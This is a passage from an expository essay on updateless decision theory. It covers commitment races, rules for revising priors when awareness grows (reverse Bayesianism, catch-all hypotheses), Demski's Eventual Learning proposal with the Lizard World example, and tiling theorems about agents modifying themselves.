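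This last reason is weaker if other agents refuse to reward those who make themselves stubborn. In Yudkowsky's (2016) *Ultimatum Game*, a Proposer offers to split $10 and a Responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Suppose the Responder is a robot whose code rejects any offer below $9. A Proposer following CDT or EDT will offer $9, since keeping $1 is better than nothing. But if everyone did so, any agent that could rewrite itself would turn itself into such a robot. Yudkowsky therefore advises offering $9 with a probability of at most 55 per cent. The robot's expected payoff is then at most $4.95, slightly less than an even split. The advice doesn't extend to nature. A farmer should not reject a field because it yields an "unfair" amount of grain, since nobody designed the field to extract a better deal.

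An agent deciding whether to close its mind must also estimate what it would lose by missing future discoveries, which it can't list in advance. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent that knows there are possibilities it has not thought of. The agent gives each action a probability ξ of producing a surprise, and gives surprises in general a value *v*\*. The action is then worth ξ*v*\* plus (1 − ξ) times its expected value under the agent's existing hypotheses. One could adapt this to Alice's decision by letting *v*\* differ between an open-minded and a closed-minded agent. If she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a surprise and she would lose 0.05 by staying open-minded, she should do so if being open-minded would be worth at least 0.5 more to her when the surprise came. But she can't work out from her existing hypotheses whether it would be.

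### A closed mind can be exploited too

Closing one's mind can also make exploitation worse. In *Clarifying 'wisdom'*, DiGiovanni (2025) imagines that Alice is about to play the ultimatum game with Bob and worries about excessive conflict. She closed-mindedly commits to accept any offer above 20 per cent. She has not thought of a better policy, which she would have preferred given her beliefs.

Yudkowsky proposes a better policy. The Responder accepts any offer at or above what it considers fair, here $5, and accepts a lower offer of *q* dollars with probability (5/(10 − *q*))^1.01. With an exponent of exactly 1, the Proposer would expect $5 from any low offer, because the lower chance of acceptance would exactly cancel the larger share. The extra 0.01 makes every low offer slightly worse for the Proposer than a fair one. An offer of $4, for example, has an 83 per cent chance of acceptance,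 so the Proposer expects just under $5 and the Responder about $3.30.

If Bob foresees the 20 per cent rule, he offers $2.01 and keeps $7.99. Under the better policy, Alice would accept that offer only 62 per cent of the time, which would bring him about $4.98 on average, so he would do best to offer $5. But Alice loses money under the better policy if Bob sincerely believes that $4 is fair and offers it regardless, because she would expect only $3.33 instead of the $4 she would get under the 20 per cent rule. Since she gains $2.99 against an exploitative Bob, she should prefer the better policy if more than about 18 per cent of the Bobs she might meet are exploitative.

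An exploitative Bob who knows about the better policy has an incentive not to mention it. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) formally models this kind of choice, in which one agent decides strategically whether to make another aware of something. Bob profits by keeping Alice unaware of a possibility, unlike the normal predictor in Chicken, which profits by making her aware of one. If Alice hears of the policy from someone else, she can adopt it if she is open-minded, and a Bob who foresaw this would have offered $5. If she is closed-minded, she will keep accepting $2.01.

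Yudkowsky's policy also suggests an option for Alice in Chicken that Macé and colleagues do not consider, since their policies specify a definite action at each history. Suppose she commits to answering a dare by daring back with a probability of just over one in ten and swerving otherwise. If the predictor's payoffs mirror hers, a normal predictor expects slightly worse than −1 from daring and exactly −1 from swerving, so it swerves. Against the crazy type she loses about 1.9 on average, so the policy is worth about −1.9*p*. At *p* = 0.3 that is −0.57, compared with −1 for *dds* and −3 for *ddd*, and it is better than both for any *p* up to about 0.53. This works only if the predictor can foresee the odds but not the outcome. If it could foresee the outcome too, it would dare whenever she was going to swerve, and randomising would do no better than the better of *ddd* and *dds*.

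## How should the revised prior be chosen?

Open-minded updatelessness specifies what Alice should do with a revised prior, but not what that prior should be. Macé and colleagues treat the rule for setting priors as an input to their model. The choice of rule can change Alice's decision, because she should swerve if her prior for the crazy predictor is above 1/10 and dare if it is below.

Under the principle of indifference, Alice's prior that the predictor is crazy is one half. Daring is then worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves. Macé and colleagues think it slightly more realistic for her to consider how evolutionary processes shape her possible counterparts' reasoning, and which strategies would result. Suppose, for illustration, that crazy and normal predictors begin in equal numbers, and that crashes leave a crazy predictor with 80 per cent as many successors as a normal one. After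 ten generations 9.7 per cent of predictors are crazy, and after twenty about 1 per cent, so Alice should dare. But crazy predictors crash only into drivers who refuse to give way. Against drivers who swerve when dared, normal predictors also dare and the two types do equally well, so half of all predictors would still be crazy. The right prior therefore depends on how drivers like Alice behave, which is what she is trying to decide.

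A problem with the principle of indifference is that the revised prior depends on how Alice divides up the possibilities. If she counts one normal type of predictor and three crazy types (those who enjoy crashes, those who dare by accident and those who wrongly expect her to swerve), the crazy types get a combined probability of 3/4. If she instead counts ten normal types and one crazy type, the crazy type gets 1/11 and she dares.

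Some philosophers, whom Pettigrew calls impermissivists in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, think that a person's total evidence fixes the probabilities she ought to have. Some of them, for example, say she should adopt the least opinionated probabilities that fit her evidence. Awareness growth poses no special difficulty for impermissivists, because they apply the same standard to the longer list of possibilities and ignore the old probabilities. Macé and colleagues similarly write that a complete solution would be a procedure for setting priors in any awareness state. They suggest starting with indifference, or with a preference for simpler or more natural hypotheses, but concede that the computation will often be intractable.

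### Keeping the old ratios

Other philosophers and economists have looked for a rule that connects a person's new probabilities to her old ones. The most popular is reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013. It requires that when someone conceives of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of her old, mutually exclusive possibilities stay the same.

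In Pettigrew's example, you are wondering about the politics of your friend Jan. You give probability 3/12 to her being a liberal, 2/12 to her being a centrist and 7/12 to her being a conservative. If you learn that she isn't a conservative, conditioning raises the other two to 3/5 and 2/5, keeping their ratio of 3 to 2. Now suppose that you learn nothing about Jan but acquire the concept of a leftist. Reverse Bayesianism moves probability the other way, from the old possibilities to the new one, in proportion to what each of them had. If you give "leftist" 1/13, the others become 3/13, 2/13 and 7/13. If you give it 1/2, they become 1/8, 1/12 and 7/24. The rule allows both, because the old possibilities stay in the ratio 3 to 2 to 7. It therefore doesn't determine the probability of the new possibility, which Alice needs.

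The rule does not constrain her choice, because a ratio requires two hypotheses and she began with only one, that the predictor is normal. The rule allows any prior for the crazy type strictly between 0 and 1.

The rule has counterexamples even where it applies. Pettigrew reports one from the philosopher Anna Mahtani. You are staying with your friend Bob, who is a tenant, and you hear someone singing in the shower. You think it is equally likely to be Bob or his landlord, so you give "Bob", "the landlord" and "a tenant" a probability of one half each. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If the ratio between "Bob" and "a tenant" has to stay at 1, the probability that some other tenant is singing must be zero.

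Pettigrew also has a counterexample to a narrower version of the rule, which avoids the overlap between "Bob" and "a tenant" by covering only the most specific, mutually exclusive possibilities. In it, you know nothing about Jan's politics and give one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative. You then learn that there are two kinds of liberal, ordoliberals and classical liberals, and still have no idea how common any of these views are. You might reasonably give each of the four positions one quarter, because you would have done so had you known about all four from the outset. An open-minded agent gives the same reason for revising its prior. But this breaks the rule, because "liberal" is now twice as probable as "conservative", when they used to be equal.

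Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, argue against the rule with the example of the filmgoer who realises that the language of tonight's film might be easy or hard. She knows that the cinema's owner has simple tastes, which makes easy language more likely, and she associates easy language with thrillers. So she becomes more confident that the film is a thriller rather than a comedy. Suppose, for illustration, she thinks that 80 per cent of the owner's films use easy language, and that three quarters of the easy films and one quarter of the hard ones are thrillers. Her probability for a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.65. She already knew about the owner, but saw no connection with the genre until she thought about the difficulty of the language.

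The same thing can happen in bargaining. Someone might have considered only counterparts who insist on the Nash solution and counterparts who accept anything, and then learn of the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Seeing that there are several respectable standards of fairness could convince her that principled counterparts are more common than she had supposed, and so change the ratio between the probabilities of her two old hypotheses.

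Romanovskiy (2022), in *A-ha, I hadn't thought of that*, accepts that reverse Bayesianism has exceptions but thinks it can still be one part of a general procedure for revising probabilities. Reverse Bayesianism is appealing because it makes the smallest change that the new awareness requires, just as conditioning makes the smallest change that new evidence requires.

Pettigrew is more sceptical, concluding that reason constrains our response to new awareness much less than our response to new evidence. He examines six practical and purely epistemic arguments for conditioning on evidence, some about a person's plans for responding to evidence and others about her response itself. When her awareness grows, these arguments support three different norms. One permits any new probabilities, another imposes modest limits, and the third ties her to her old probabilities more strictly than Pettigrew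 finds plausible.

An argument that he credits to Peter Brown helps explain the difference. Before you run a test, you can list the possible results and plan which probabilities to adopt after each. The best plan, judged by your present probabilities, is to condition on the result. You can't make such a plan for a possibility you haven't conceived of, because you can't list it and have no present probability by which to judge the plan.

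If Pettigrew is right, a prior of 0.5 for the crazy type and a prior of 0.02 may both be reasonable. Two open-minded agents with identical histories could then do opposite things without either making a mistake. But the definition of open-minded priors refers to *the* priors an agent should have assigned, which suggests there is only one such set.

### How people revise

Becker, Melkonyan and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, tested whether people keep their old ratios. In their first experiment, 344 participants in Heidelberg and Karlsruhe watched 20 draws from an urn of 24 balls worth 80 tokens each and 36 worth 190. They then estimated the probability of each prize, under a payment scheme that rewarded honest estimates. Next the experimenters brought out a hidden second urn and drew one ball from it to reveal a new prize, worth 15 tokens for some participants and 375 for others.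 They tipped its 15 balls into the first urn and asked for all the estimates again.

The extra balls lowered the true probabilities of the old prizes from 40 and 60 per cent to 32 and 48 per cent, leaving their ratio at 2 to 3. Participants lowered their estimates too, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. According to figures that Becker and colleagues presented at a 2023 conference, the average ratio moved by no more than 0.04 in any of the four groups. But only 68 of 343 individuals kept the ratio exactly the same, and the others' increases and decreases mostly cancelled out.

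The experimenters had made clear that the second urn held none of the old prizes, so participants had no reason to change the ratio. In the published version of the study, *Revising beliefs in light of unforeseen events* (2025), Becker and colleagues also consider situations where a regime change is possible. In those situations, people eventually abandoned their model of the old world and adopted a completely different one. So people seem to keep their old ratios when the old world is clearly still part of the new one, and to give them up when it may not be. That fits the philosophers' view that the rule is sound in some cases but not all.

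Participants in the first experiment also rarely gave any probability to prizes they had not seen. Before the second urn appeared, 327 of the 344 gave the two prizes they had seen probabilities that added up to 100 per cent. Even of the 193 whom the experimenters had warned that new kinds of ball might be added, 182 did the same, though they may have been judging the urn only as it stood.

People behaved differently when asked directly about the unknown. In the second experiment, 174 participants at Warwick drew 30 marbles one at a time from each of four virtual urns, which held 100 marbles each in two to four colours. After each draw, they estimated how many of the 100 were of each colour they had seen and how many were of colours they had not seen. About a third still expected an unseen colour after the thirtieth draw.

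When a new colour appeared, participants assigned more probability to it and the remaining unseen colours combined than they had assigned to all unseen colours just before. Becker and colleagues attribute this to a known bias, in which people find a possibility more probable once someone has spelled it out. Part of the increase may be reasonable, since drawing a new colour is evidence that unseen colours are common. Still, once someone like Alice has the crazy predictor vividly in mind, she may well give it more probability than she would have set aside for unknown types of opponent.

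### Reserving probability for the unconceived

Wenmackers and Romeijn build such a reserve into Bayesian reasoning with their catch-all hypothesis. The "vocal" version gives the catch-all a symbol in place of a numerical prior. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the agent subtracts a numerical prior for it from that symbol and leaves the remainder for the next catch-all. The "silent" version drops the symbol and states every probability on the assumption that one of the explicit hypotheses is true. The agent gives the new hypothesis whatever probability it chooses and shrinks the others in proportion. In both versions, the food inspector who suspects contaminated test strips keeps the same odds of carelessness to care, as in reverse Bayesianism, and still has to choose the probability of the new hypothesis herself.

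The catch-all gets a symbol because it is hard to see what number it should have. Romanovskiy argues that it should have neither a definite prior nor a definite likelihood (the probability of the evidence if the catch-all is true). "None of the above" doesn't imply any particular probability of five infected dishes. An inspector who only wants to compare careful kitchens with careless ones can leave the symbol in place. But Alice has to compare the expected values of two policies, which she can't do if one of the terms has no number. She must either ignore the catch-all, as in the silent version, or guess a number for it.

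Open-mindedness of this kind also has a drawback that Wenmackers and Romeijn did not examine. If an ordinary Bayesian starts with a list of hypotheses that includes the true one, then with probability 1 her predictions will converge to those of someone who knows the truth. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, prove that the open-minded versions of Bayesianism lose this guarantee, even when the true hypothesis is on the agent's list.

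The danger is an endless stream of false hypotheses tailored to the data so far. Suppose an agent has seen 20 tosses of a fair coin and already has "the coin is fair" on its list of hypotheses. Someone then proposes that the coin was bound to produce exactly this sequence and will land heads next. The new hypothesis gives the observed sequence probability 1, whereas the fair-coin hypothesis gives it less than one in a million. Even with a prior of one in a thousand, the new hypothesis gets a probability of about 99.9 per cent. The next toss refutes it half the time, but someone can then propose another hypothesis that fits all 21 tosses. The agent can therefore go on being nearly certain of one false hypothesis after another forever, even though the true one was on its list from the start.

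Sterkenburg and de Heide's repair is to make the open-minded Bayesian "forward-looking", so that she gives a new hypothesis no credit for fitting old data. She treats it as if it had assigned the past observations the same probability she did. The coin hypothesis then enters at its prior of one in a thousand and can gain probability only by predicting later tosses correctly. She also limits the priors of new hypotheses, which must come out of the probability she has left for the catch-all. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that these two changes restore a version of the guarantee.

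An open-minded updateless agent already does something like the first part of this, since its prior is supposed to leave out what it has observed. But Macé and colleagues do not limit the total weight of new hypotheses, so an agent can drift a long way from its original prior. If it gives each new hypothesis 10 per cent and shrinks the rest in proportion, the original hypotheses have less than half of the total probability after seven additions. If it had instead reserved 20 per cent for everything it had not thought of, the total for the original hypotheses could never fall below 80 per cent.

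But a limit can shut out good ideas as well as bad ones. Wenmackers and Romeijn report the philosopher John Earman's complaint that taking new theories out of a catch-all gives later ones smaller and smaller probabilities, and does not describe scientific revolutions well. They think their own version avoids this, because their catch-all has no definite size. Sterkenburg and de Heide need a definite limit for their proof, so they can't reply in the same way. In Chicken, if Alice had reserved only 8 per cent for new hypotheses, her prior for the crazy type could never reach 1/10, so she would dare however good the arguments for a higher prior were.

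### Would a catch-all from the start be enough?

In the discussion of Macé and colleagues' post, the reader who thought that revocable commitments give up value also questioned whether Alice needs to revise her prior at all. If she knows that her model is imperfect, she can be more cautious from the start, which amounts to using a different probability distribution. She can then choose the best policy under that distribution and stick to it.

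The reply was that Alice should include a catch-all, but would still have to choose between her old prior and a more detailed one. Suppose she reserves 20 per cent for unknown types of predictor and guesses that resolving to dare would give her an average payoff of −3 against them. Daring is then worth −0.6, compared with −1 for swerving, so she resolves to dare. The predictor dares, and she thinks of the crazy type. On reflection, she decides that she should have given it 15 of the 20 percentage points. Daring is now worth 0.15 × (−10) + 0.05 × (−3) = −1.65, so she ought to have planned to swerve. She dares if she keeps her original distribution, but swerves if she evaluates her commitment from the more detailed prior.

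Macé and colleagues prefer the more detailed prior. The 3 was only Alice's guess about opponents she couldn't describe, and she now has a better idea of most of them. A larger catch-all would not remove the problem. If she had reserved 40 per cent at the same average cost, daring would have been worth −1.2 and she would have planned to swerve from the start. Every normal predictor would then dare against her, even if crazy ones turned out to be very rare.

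### Can hindsight be kept out?

After the predictor has dared, Alice works out what her prior should have been at time 0. If the dare influences the number she arrives at, she is partly updating on it, which an updateless agent is meant to avoid.

A small influence from hindsight would be enough to change her decision. Suppose the right prior for the crazy type is 0.02, or odds of 1 to 49. The threshold of 1/10 is odds of 1 to 9, so she will swerve if hindsight inflates the odds by a factor of about 5.5.

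One way the dare can influence Alice is through the weight she gives the new hypothesis. In a 2022 version of their paper, Becker and colleagues cite psychological findings that people who learn an outcome often revise their view of what they had believed beforehand, and note that this could lead people to break the old ratios. Alice, for example, might come to think she ought to have expected an opponent who dares.

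The other way is through the list of hypotheses, which can mislead her even if she weighs everything on it impartially. Suppose a driver with plenty of time before the game would have thought of twenty ways in which a predictor might be abnormal and given each 2 per cent, for a total of 40 per cent. One of the twenty is daring whatever the other driver does. If the other nineteen kinds would swerve against someone who always dares, a resolve to dare is worth −0.2, so the driver should make it. Alice, in the middle of the game, thinks only of the one abnormal kind that the dare suggests to her. She also gives abnormal predictors 40 per cent in total, but she assigns it all to the crazy type and swerves.

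Meacham's cohesive decision theory, in its original form, excludes hindsight in both respects because it uses the agent's initial credences, which later events can't change, although the agent might misremember them. An agent loses this protection if it replaces them with the credences it should have had, to account for the crazy predictor.

Kokotajlo, in the same discussion, found the idea of a reconstructed prior "fishy". He objected that it presupposes a clean distinction between empirical evidence, which the agent sets aside, and a priori reasoning, which it keeps. Even if such a distinction exists, he thought the race to influence priors would continue in a priori reasoning. The reply used a version of the counterfactual mugging in which the outcome depends on a mathematical statement instead of a coin. If the agent first thinks of the statement and sees a proof of it at the same moment,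 it has to ask what probability it should have given the statement without the proof, and nobody knows how to set such priors. This difficulty is real, according to the reply, but it affects every decision theory that relies on priors over mathematical statements.

Alice's position is somewhat easier, because time 0 is a moment in her own life. She can keep everything she knew by then and set aside only what she has observed since. But her reasoning since then is hard to separate from those observations. After the dare, she might work out how a taste for crashing could evolve and find the argument convincing. The argument contains no new evidence, but she looked for it because of the dare, and she may not have looked as hard for opposing arguments.

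One safeguard is the general standard that an open-minded agent reapplies each time its awareness grows. If the standard weights each hypothesis only by its content, and not by what made the agent think of it, a dare can't affect the weights directly, but it can still affect which hypotheses the agent considers.

Alice could ask someone who hasn't seen the game to assign the priors. She would have to list the crazy type among other unusual types of predictor, since asking about it alone would reveal that something had brought it to mind. An AI system could even give the same list to a saved copy of itself from time 0. But someone has to think of the other types first, and an agent that committed early to win a race did so before it had time to.

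## Should an updateless agent eventually accept what it observes?

Macé and colleagues try to keep all of an agent's observations out of its revised prior. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues for letting them in slowly. On this view, the agent still chooses whole policies from the standpoint of an earlier time, but that time advances at a lag, so every observation eventually becomes part of the prior.

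### One coin, every week

Demski begins with a counterfactual mugging that repeats forever. A predictor tosses a fair coin once, and it lands heads. Because of that toss, the predictor asks the agent for $100 every week. If the coin had landed tails, the predictor would have given the agent $10,000 in every week for which the agent would have paid on heads. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments and values money somewhat less the later it comes, which keeps the totals finite.

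Suppose a dollar next week is worth 99 cents today. A dollar a week for ever is then worth $100 now, so paying for ever costs $10,000 on heads and brings $1 million on tails. Ex ante, this policy is worth $495,000. Stopping early is always worse, because each further week adds an expected gain of $4,950, so a UDT agent never stops. By the hundredth week it has known for almost two years that the coin landed heads, but this gives it no reason to stop, because its reason for paying never depended on doubt about how the coin landed.

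Demski expects many readers to pay happily for a few weeks but feel foolish by the hundredth week. For anyone who would still pay, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of π. An agent that has not calculated the digit may reasonably give 0 and 1 a probability of one half each, so the expected-value calculation is the same. But in this version the branch with the $10,000 is mathematically impossible, and the agent can confirm this with a computer at any time. If it chooses its policy from the prior it had before checking, it keeps paying for the benefit of a world that could not have existed.

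Wei Dai, who devised UDT, wrote in the comments that its behaviour in the repeated mugging seemed fine. Another reader pointed out that the repeated mugging resembles a single mugging in which the predictor asks for a recurring payment. Demski agreed that the example mostly persuades people who already share his intuition, and said that a different example makes the case better.

### Lizard World

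In a thought experiment, the agent's prior comes from the description of the problem, but a real agent would have to find out which problem it faces. According to Demski, it must have learned a fair amount about the world and have enough evidence to be confident that it is being mugged. Its prior must also contain nothing else that would sway its choice. An updateless agent will rarely meet this last condition, because possibilities it has already ruled out still affect how it ranks its policies.

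His example is a prior that gives equal probability to being born on Earth and being born in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake and reward anyone whose policy agrees with updateful decision theory. A predictor on Earth offers the agent a single mugging, in which it could lose $100 or win $10,000. Planning to pay is worth $4,950 on Earth, and planning to refuse is worth the lizards' reward in Lizard World. If the reward is more than $4,950, the updateless agent refuses, although it can see that it is on Earth. With a prior of one in a thousand for Lizard World, the reward would have to exceed about $4.9 million, but a hypothesis can include a reward of any size.

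An ordinary agent would refuse a mugging too, but the more general danger is that an updateless agent will obey arbitrary commands. Suppose it runs a shop and has found that apples earn $500 a week more than pears. Its prior gave one chance in a thousand to a world where lizards pay $1 million a week to anyone who would stock pears on Earth. Pears are then worth $1,000 a week ex ante and apples $499.50, so the agent stocks pears forever. An updateful agent would see no lizards and stock apples.

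Agents need broad priors to learn, because an agent can't come to believe something it gave no probability. The Solomonoff prior, a standard choice in the theory, gives some probability to every computable world, including many strange ones, and more to worlds with shorter descriptions. Demski argues that this breadth, which lets an updateful agent learn anything, can stop an updateless agent from acting on what it has learned.

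One reader replied that the strange worlds might cancel out. For every world that rewards pears there may be another that rewards apples, and only an imbalance would affect the agent's choice. Demski conceded that he had overstated the problem but still thought it unlikely that everything would cancel. He expected that, under a broad prior not designed with this in mind, imaginary alternatives would often influence the agent more than its knowledge of its own world does. In the shop, the two kinds of lizard would have to balance to within about one part in two thousand of the total probability, or one part in two million if the rewards were $1 billion instead of $1 million. A limit on how much any outcome can be worth would make this balance easier to achieve.

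Dai doubted that the problem was special to UDT. An ordinary Bayesian might assign a high prior to a god who never intervenes in this life but rewards people after death for not eating apples, and so might never eat one. If sensible priors solve that problem by giving such gods a low probability, why wouldn't they solve this one too? Dai also thought the difficulty had more to do with philosophy than with learning, since philosophers still have to work out what our priors should be.

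Demski answered that an updateful agent has three defences against a strange hypothesis. Evidence can lower the hypothesis's probability, a preference for simple hypotheses can keep it low from the start, and the designers can correct the agent's estimates of value directly. These defences do little for an updateless agent. It ranks policies by the prior, so later evidence and feedback do not change the weight it gives the lizard hypothesis. A preference for simplicity does not particularly count against that hypothesis either, because the lizards could reward behaviour in many worlds at once, which avoids the longer description needed to single out Earth.

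The first of these defences works poorly against Dai's God, because a being who leaves no trace before death is equally compatible with any evidence. Both updateless agents and ordinary Bayesians are therefore vulnerable to hypotheses they can't test. Unlike an ordinary Bayesian, an updateless agent is also vulnerable to hypotheses it has tested and found to be false.

### Two conditions on learning

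Demski states what is missing in two ways. Let *P*₀ be the agent's original prior, and let *P*ₙ be the probabilities it would have if it updated on everything it observed up to time *n*.

*Learning-UDT* requires that, for every *n*, there is some time after which the agent always acts as UDT recommends with prior *P*ₙ. This includes the original prior, *P*₀, so the original and updated priors must all end up recommending the same actions. No agent can meet this condition in the shop, where *P*₀ always favours pears and a prior that excludes lizards always favours apples. The same is true in the repeated mugging, where *P*₀ recommends paying every week and any prior that includes the toss recommends refusing.

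*Eventual Learning* requires less agreement. At each time *t*, the agent follows UDT with prior *P*_f(t), where *f* increases without bound. The agent's prior may lag far behind its evidence, but every observation eventually enters it. The agent therefore eventually stops paying in the repeated mugging and obeying the lizards.

Demski uses Eventual Learning to question what UDT has achieved, though he does not claim that Eventual Learning is a true requirement of rationality. People developed UDT to solve certain decision problems, but a realistic agent has to learn which problem it faces, and nothing in UDT ensures that this learning will affect what it does. He considers it "somewhat imaginary" to say that UDT solves the counterfactual mugging. He leaves open whether a prior could be rich enough to learn from and free enough of lizards for ordinary UDT to satisfy both conditions.

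### How far behind should the prior lag?

The function *f* sets how updateless the agent is. If *f* is constant at 0, the agent follows UDT and always uses its original prior. It fails Eventual Learning because *f* never grows. If *f*(*t*) = *t*, the agent uses everything it has observed, so it is updateful. Schedules such as *f*(*t*) = √*t*, rounded down, fall between these two. In week 100, an agent with this schedule ranks its policies by what it knew in week 10.

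Suppose the agent sees the coin land heads in week 20 and the predictor's demands begin at once. The square-root schedule reaches 20 in week 400, so the agent accepts the observation then and stops paying. By that point it has made 380 payments, totalling $38,000. Had the coin landed tails, the same policy would have earned it $3.8 million. If money loses 1 per cent of its value each week, the policy's expected value at the time of the toss is about $484,000, or 98 per cent of the expected value of paying for ever.

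The next table compares several schedules. Its last column assumes that the agent established in week 3 that there are no lizards. The figures follow from Demski's definition but do not appear in his post.

| Prior used in week *t* | Payments on the coin seen in week 20 | Week in which it stops obeying lizards |
|---|---|---|
| *P*₀ (UDT) | For ever | Never |
| log₂ *t*, rounded down | For about 20,000 years | 8 |
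| √*t*, rounded down | 380 weeks | 9 |
| *t* − 1 | One week | 4 |
| *t* (updateful) | None | 3 |
| *t* until week 10, then always *P*₁₀ | For ever | 3 |

With the slow schedules, the agent absorbs its early observations quickly and its later ones very slowly. This suits Demski's purpose, because an agent tends to find out early what sort of world it lives in, while coin tosses keep coming. He wants an agent that faces a series of muggings, each with a fresh coin, to learn to pay every time. A one-week lag is enough if the predictor asks in the same week that the agent sees the coin, but if the predictor waited two weeks, the agent would refuse. Under the square-root schedule the lag keeps growing, to 90 weeks by week 100, so the agent will eventually pay a predictor who always waits the same length of time.

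The definition doesn't determine which of these schedules is right, since both the agent that pays once and the agent that pays for 20,000 years satisfy Eventual Learning. A long lag also hurts the agent when the lizards are harder to rule out. If ruling them out takes until week 100, an agent on the square-root schedule keeps stocking pears until week 10,000, more than 190 years after it began.

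The last row of the table is a different remedy. *pitfalls of building udt agents*, a later post on the Alignment Forum, recommends a similar one. The post argues that a sufficiently powerful agent would choose to stop updating, but only for future decisions, and has no strong reason to ignore what it already knows. It concludes that agents should learn first and become updateless afterwards. It advises a person tempted by UDT to adopt it relative to fairly recent beliefs, perhaps everything they know now. This amounts to choosing a later time 0. Doing so deals with any lizards the agent has ruled out by then and keeps the full gain from later coins. But *f* stops growing, so Eventual Learning fails, and a strange hypothesis that survives the learning period will influence the agent for ever.

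### Prior reasons and good reasons

An imaginary critic in Demski's post argues that an updateless agent departs from the best course in its own branch only when it has a good reason, which is that its policy affects what happens in other branches. Eventual Learning requires the agent to ignore that reason.

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) makes the critic's point precise with a variant of the mugging. The predictor asks for $10 on heads and gives $100 on tails, and every possible bias of its coin is equally likely. Before the toss that counts, it shows the agent some practice tosses. If the agent sees 12 heads in a row, the probability of heads on the next toss is 13/14, or about 93 per cent.

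In one version, if the final toss lands tails, the predictor considers only what the agent would have done after seeing those same practice tosses. Paying is worthwhile only if the probability of heads is below 10/11, about 91 per cent, and here it is higher, so the agent refuses. In the other version, the predictor pays the $100 on tails with a probability equal to the overall chance that the agent would have paid, across all the practice results it might have seen. Planning to pay after any given practice result then costs at most $10 times the probability of that result and brings in $50 times the same probability, because the final toss lands tails half the time overall. The agent therefore pays regardless of the practice results.

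The agent has the same prior in both versions. It acts on the practice tosses in one version because the predictor takes them into account, and ignores them in the other because the predictor ignores them. More generally, Demski and colleagues show that an updateless agent acts as if it had updated whenever its choice has a negligible effect on the value and probability of other branches.

Demski agrees that if we trust the prior, updating is never better than not updating, and is sometimes worse. But the writer of a thought experiment stipulates that the prior describes the situation correctly, and an agent with a broad prior has no such guarantee. In his words, "'Prior reason' is not the same as 'good reason'." Lizard World gives the shopkeeper a prior reason to stock pears. Whether it is a good reason depends on whether Lizard World deserved a prior probability of one in a thousand, and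 the critic has not argued that it did.

Instead of changing the decision theory, one could restrict the prior so that it allows only limited connections between branches. The critic objects that reality might contain a predictor who comes back every week forever, and that a prior which excludes this is a delusion. Demski grants that such things are possible. He compares the restriction to a common assumption in research on learning, that the environment contains no deadly traps, since an agent that might die from any experiment can't explore safely. He also suspects that agents with limited computing power would satisfy something like the restriction anyway, because they can believe in only finitely many such connections at a time.

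### Would it want to stop learning?

The critic's most serious objection is that an agent which satisfies Eventual Learning will want to stop satisfying it. Just before the coin toss in week 20, the agent with the square-root schedule can foresee that it will stop paying in week 400. By its current prior, the payments it will skip are good bets, together worth about $10,900 at the time of the toss, so it would pay nearly that much to make itself fully updateless. It will still want to do this in week 399, because its prior will not yet include the toss. An updateful agent has the same problem on a larger scale, and this dynamic inconsistency is what led people to UDT.

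Demski replied that nobody had proved that UDT does any better. A property of an agent "tiles" if the agent has no motive to change it in itself or its successors. In 2024 Demski knew of no theorem that UDT tiles. He also expected that an agent with a broad prior would modify itself out of ignorance.

A later result supersedes the first half of this reply. Demski and colleagues proved in 2025 that UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once, never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. The proof makes a fairness assumption, that a policy's value depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For any policy that includes self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it and therefore has the same value.

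The theorem does not show that such an agent is wise to trust its prior, since all the expected values are calculated from that prior. A broad prior could also violate the theorem's fairness assumption. For example, an agent that gives some probability to lizards who pay people for editing their own code does not regard its environment as fair in this sense. The theorem therefore does not refute the second half of Demski's reply, about ignorance.

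Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the result because an agent that settles its whole policy in one calculation has no later decisions to trust. They also proved tiling theorems for UDT 1.0, which chooses one action at a time, but these need stronger assumptions. The more informative one requires the agent to judge how good its best future action will be as accurately as if it already knew which action that was. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is.

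Lukas Finnveden thinks the conjecture is probably false for agents that reason evidentially. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* describes a case in which Alice and Bob each choose an agent to act for them. The agents then play a game in which each can pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice can send a robot that never pays or an agent that follows an updateless version of EDT. She thinks Bob is equally likely to send either, and that if both send the updateless kind, the two agents will almost certainly act alike. No one can observe or predict anyone else's choice.

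An updateless agent sent by Alice would pay. It takes its own paying as strong evidence that a similar agent on Bob's side pays too, so it expects −$1 + ½ × $10 = $4 if it pays and roughly nothing if it refuses. But Alice's choice of agent is not evidence of what Bob or his agent will do, so her chance of receiving $10 is the same whichever agent she sends. She therefore sends the robot, which saves her $1. Finnveden concludes that an agent following EDT would want its successor to cooperate with those the original agent was correlated with, not with those the successor is correlated with.

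In the comments on Demski's post, Finnveden argued that the same reasoning applies to an agent that is already updateless. Its decisions now and later may be correlated with different things. For example, a human who programs an AI is probably correlated mostly with other humans and other evolved species, while a superintelligence that descends from that AI a thousand years later is probably correlated mostly with other superintelligences. The earlier agent has no reason to let the later one make sacrifices because of correlations that the earlier one doesn't share.

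Demski answered that every tiling theorem depends on assumptions, and that one could rule this case out by assuming that committing early to an action has the same correlations as taking it later. He called this a big assumption, but expected that a justification of UDT would need it. Finnveden agreed that it would probably be enough but doubted that it holds in practice. The 2025 theorems make an assumption of this kind. The main theorem for UDT 1.0 assumes that modifying oneself to take a later action is exactly as good as simply taking it, and Alice's situation violates that.

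So the charge of instability applies to both sides, though not equally. The agent with the square-root schedule wants to change itself even in a plain coin toss with nobody else to cooperate with. An updateless agent does not, but it may want to change itself in other situations, for example if its earlier and later decisions have different correlations, as in Alice's case, or if its prior includes lizards who pay for self-modification.

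### Updateless about physics but not about logic

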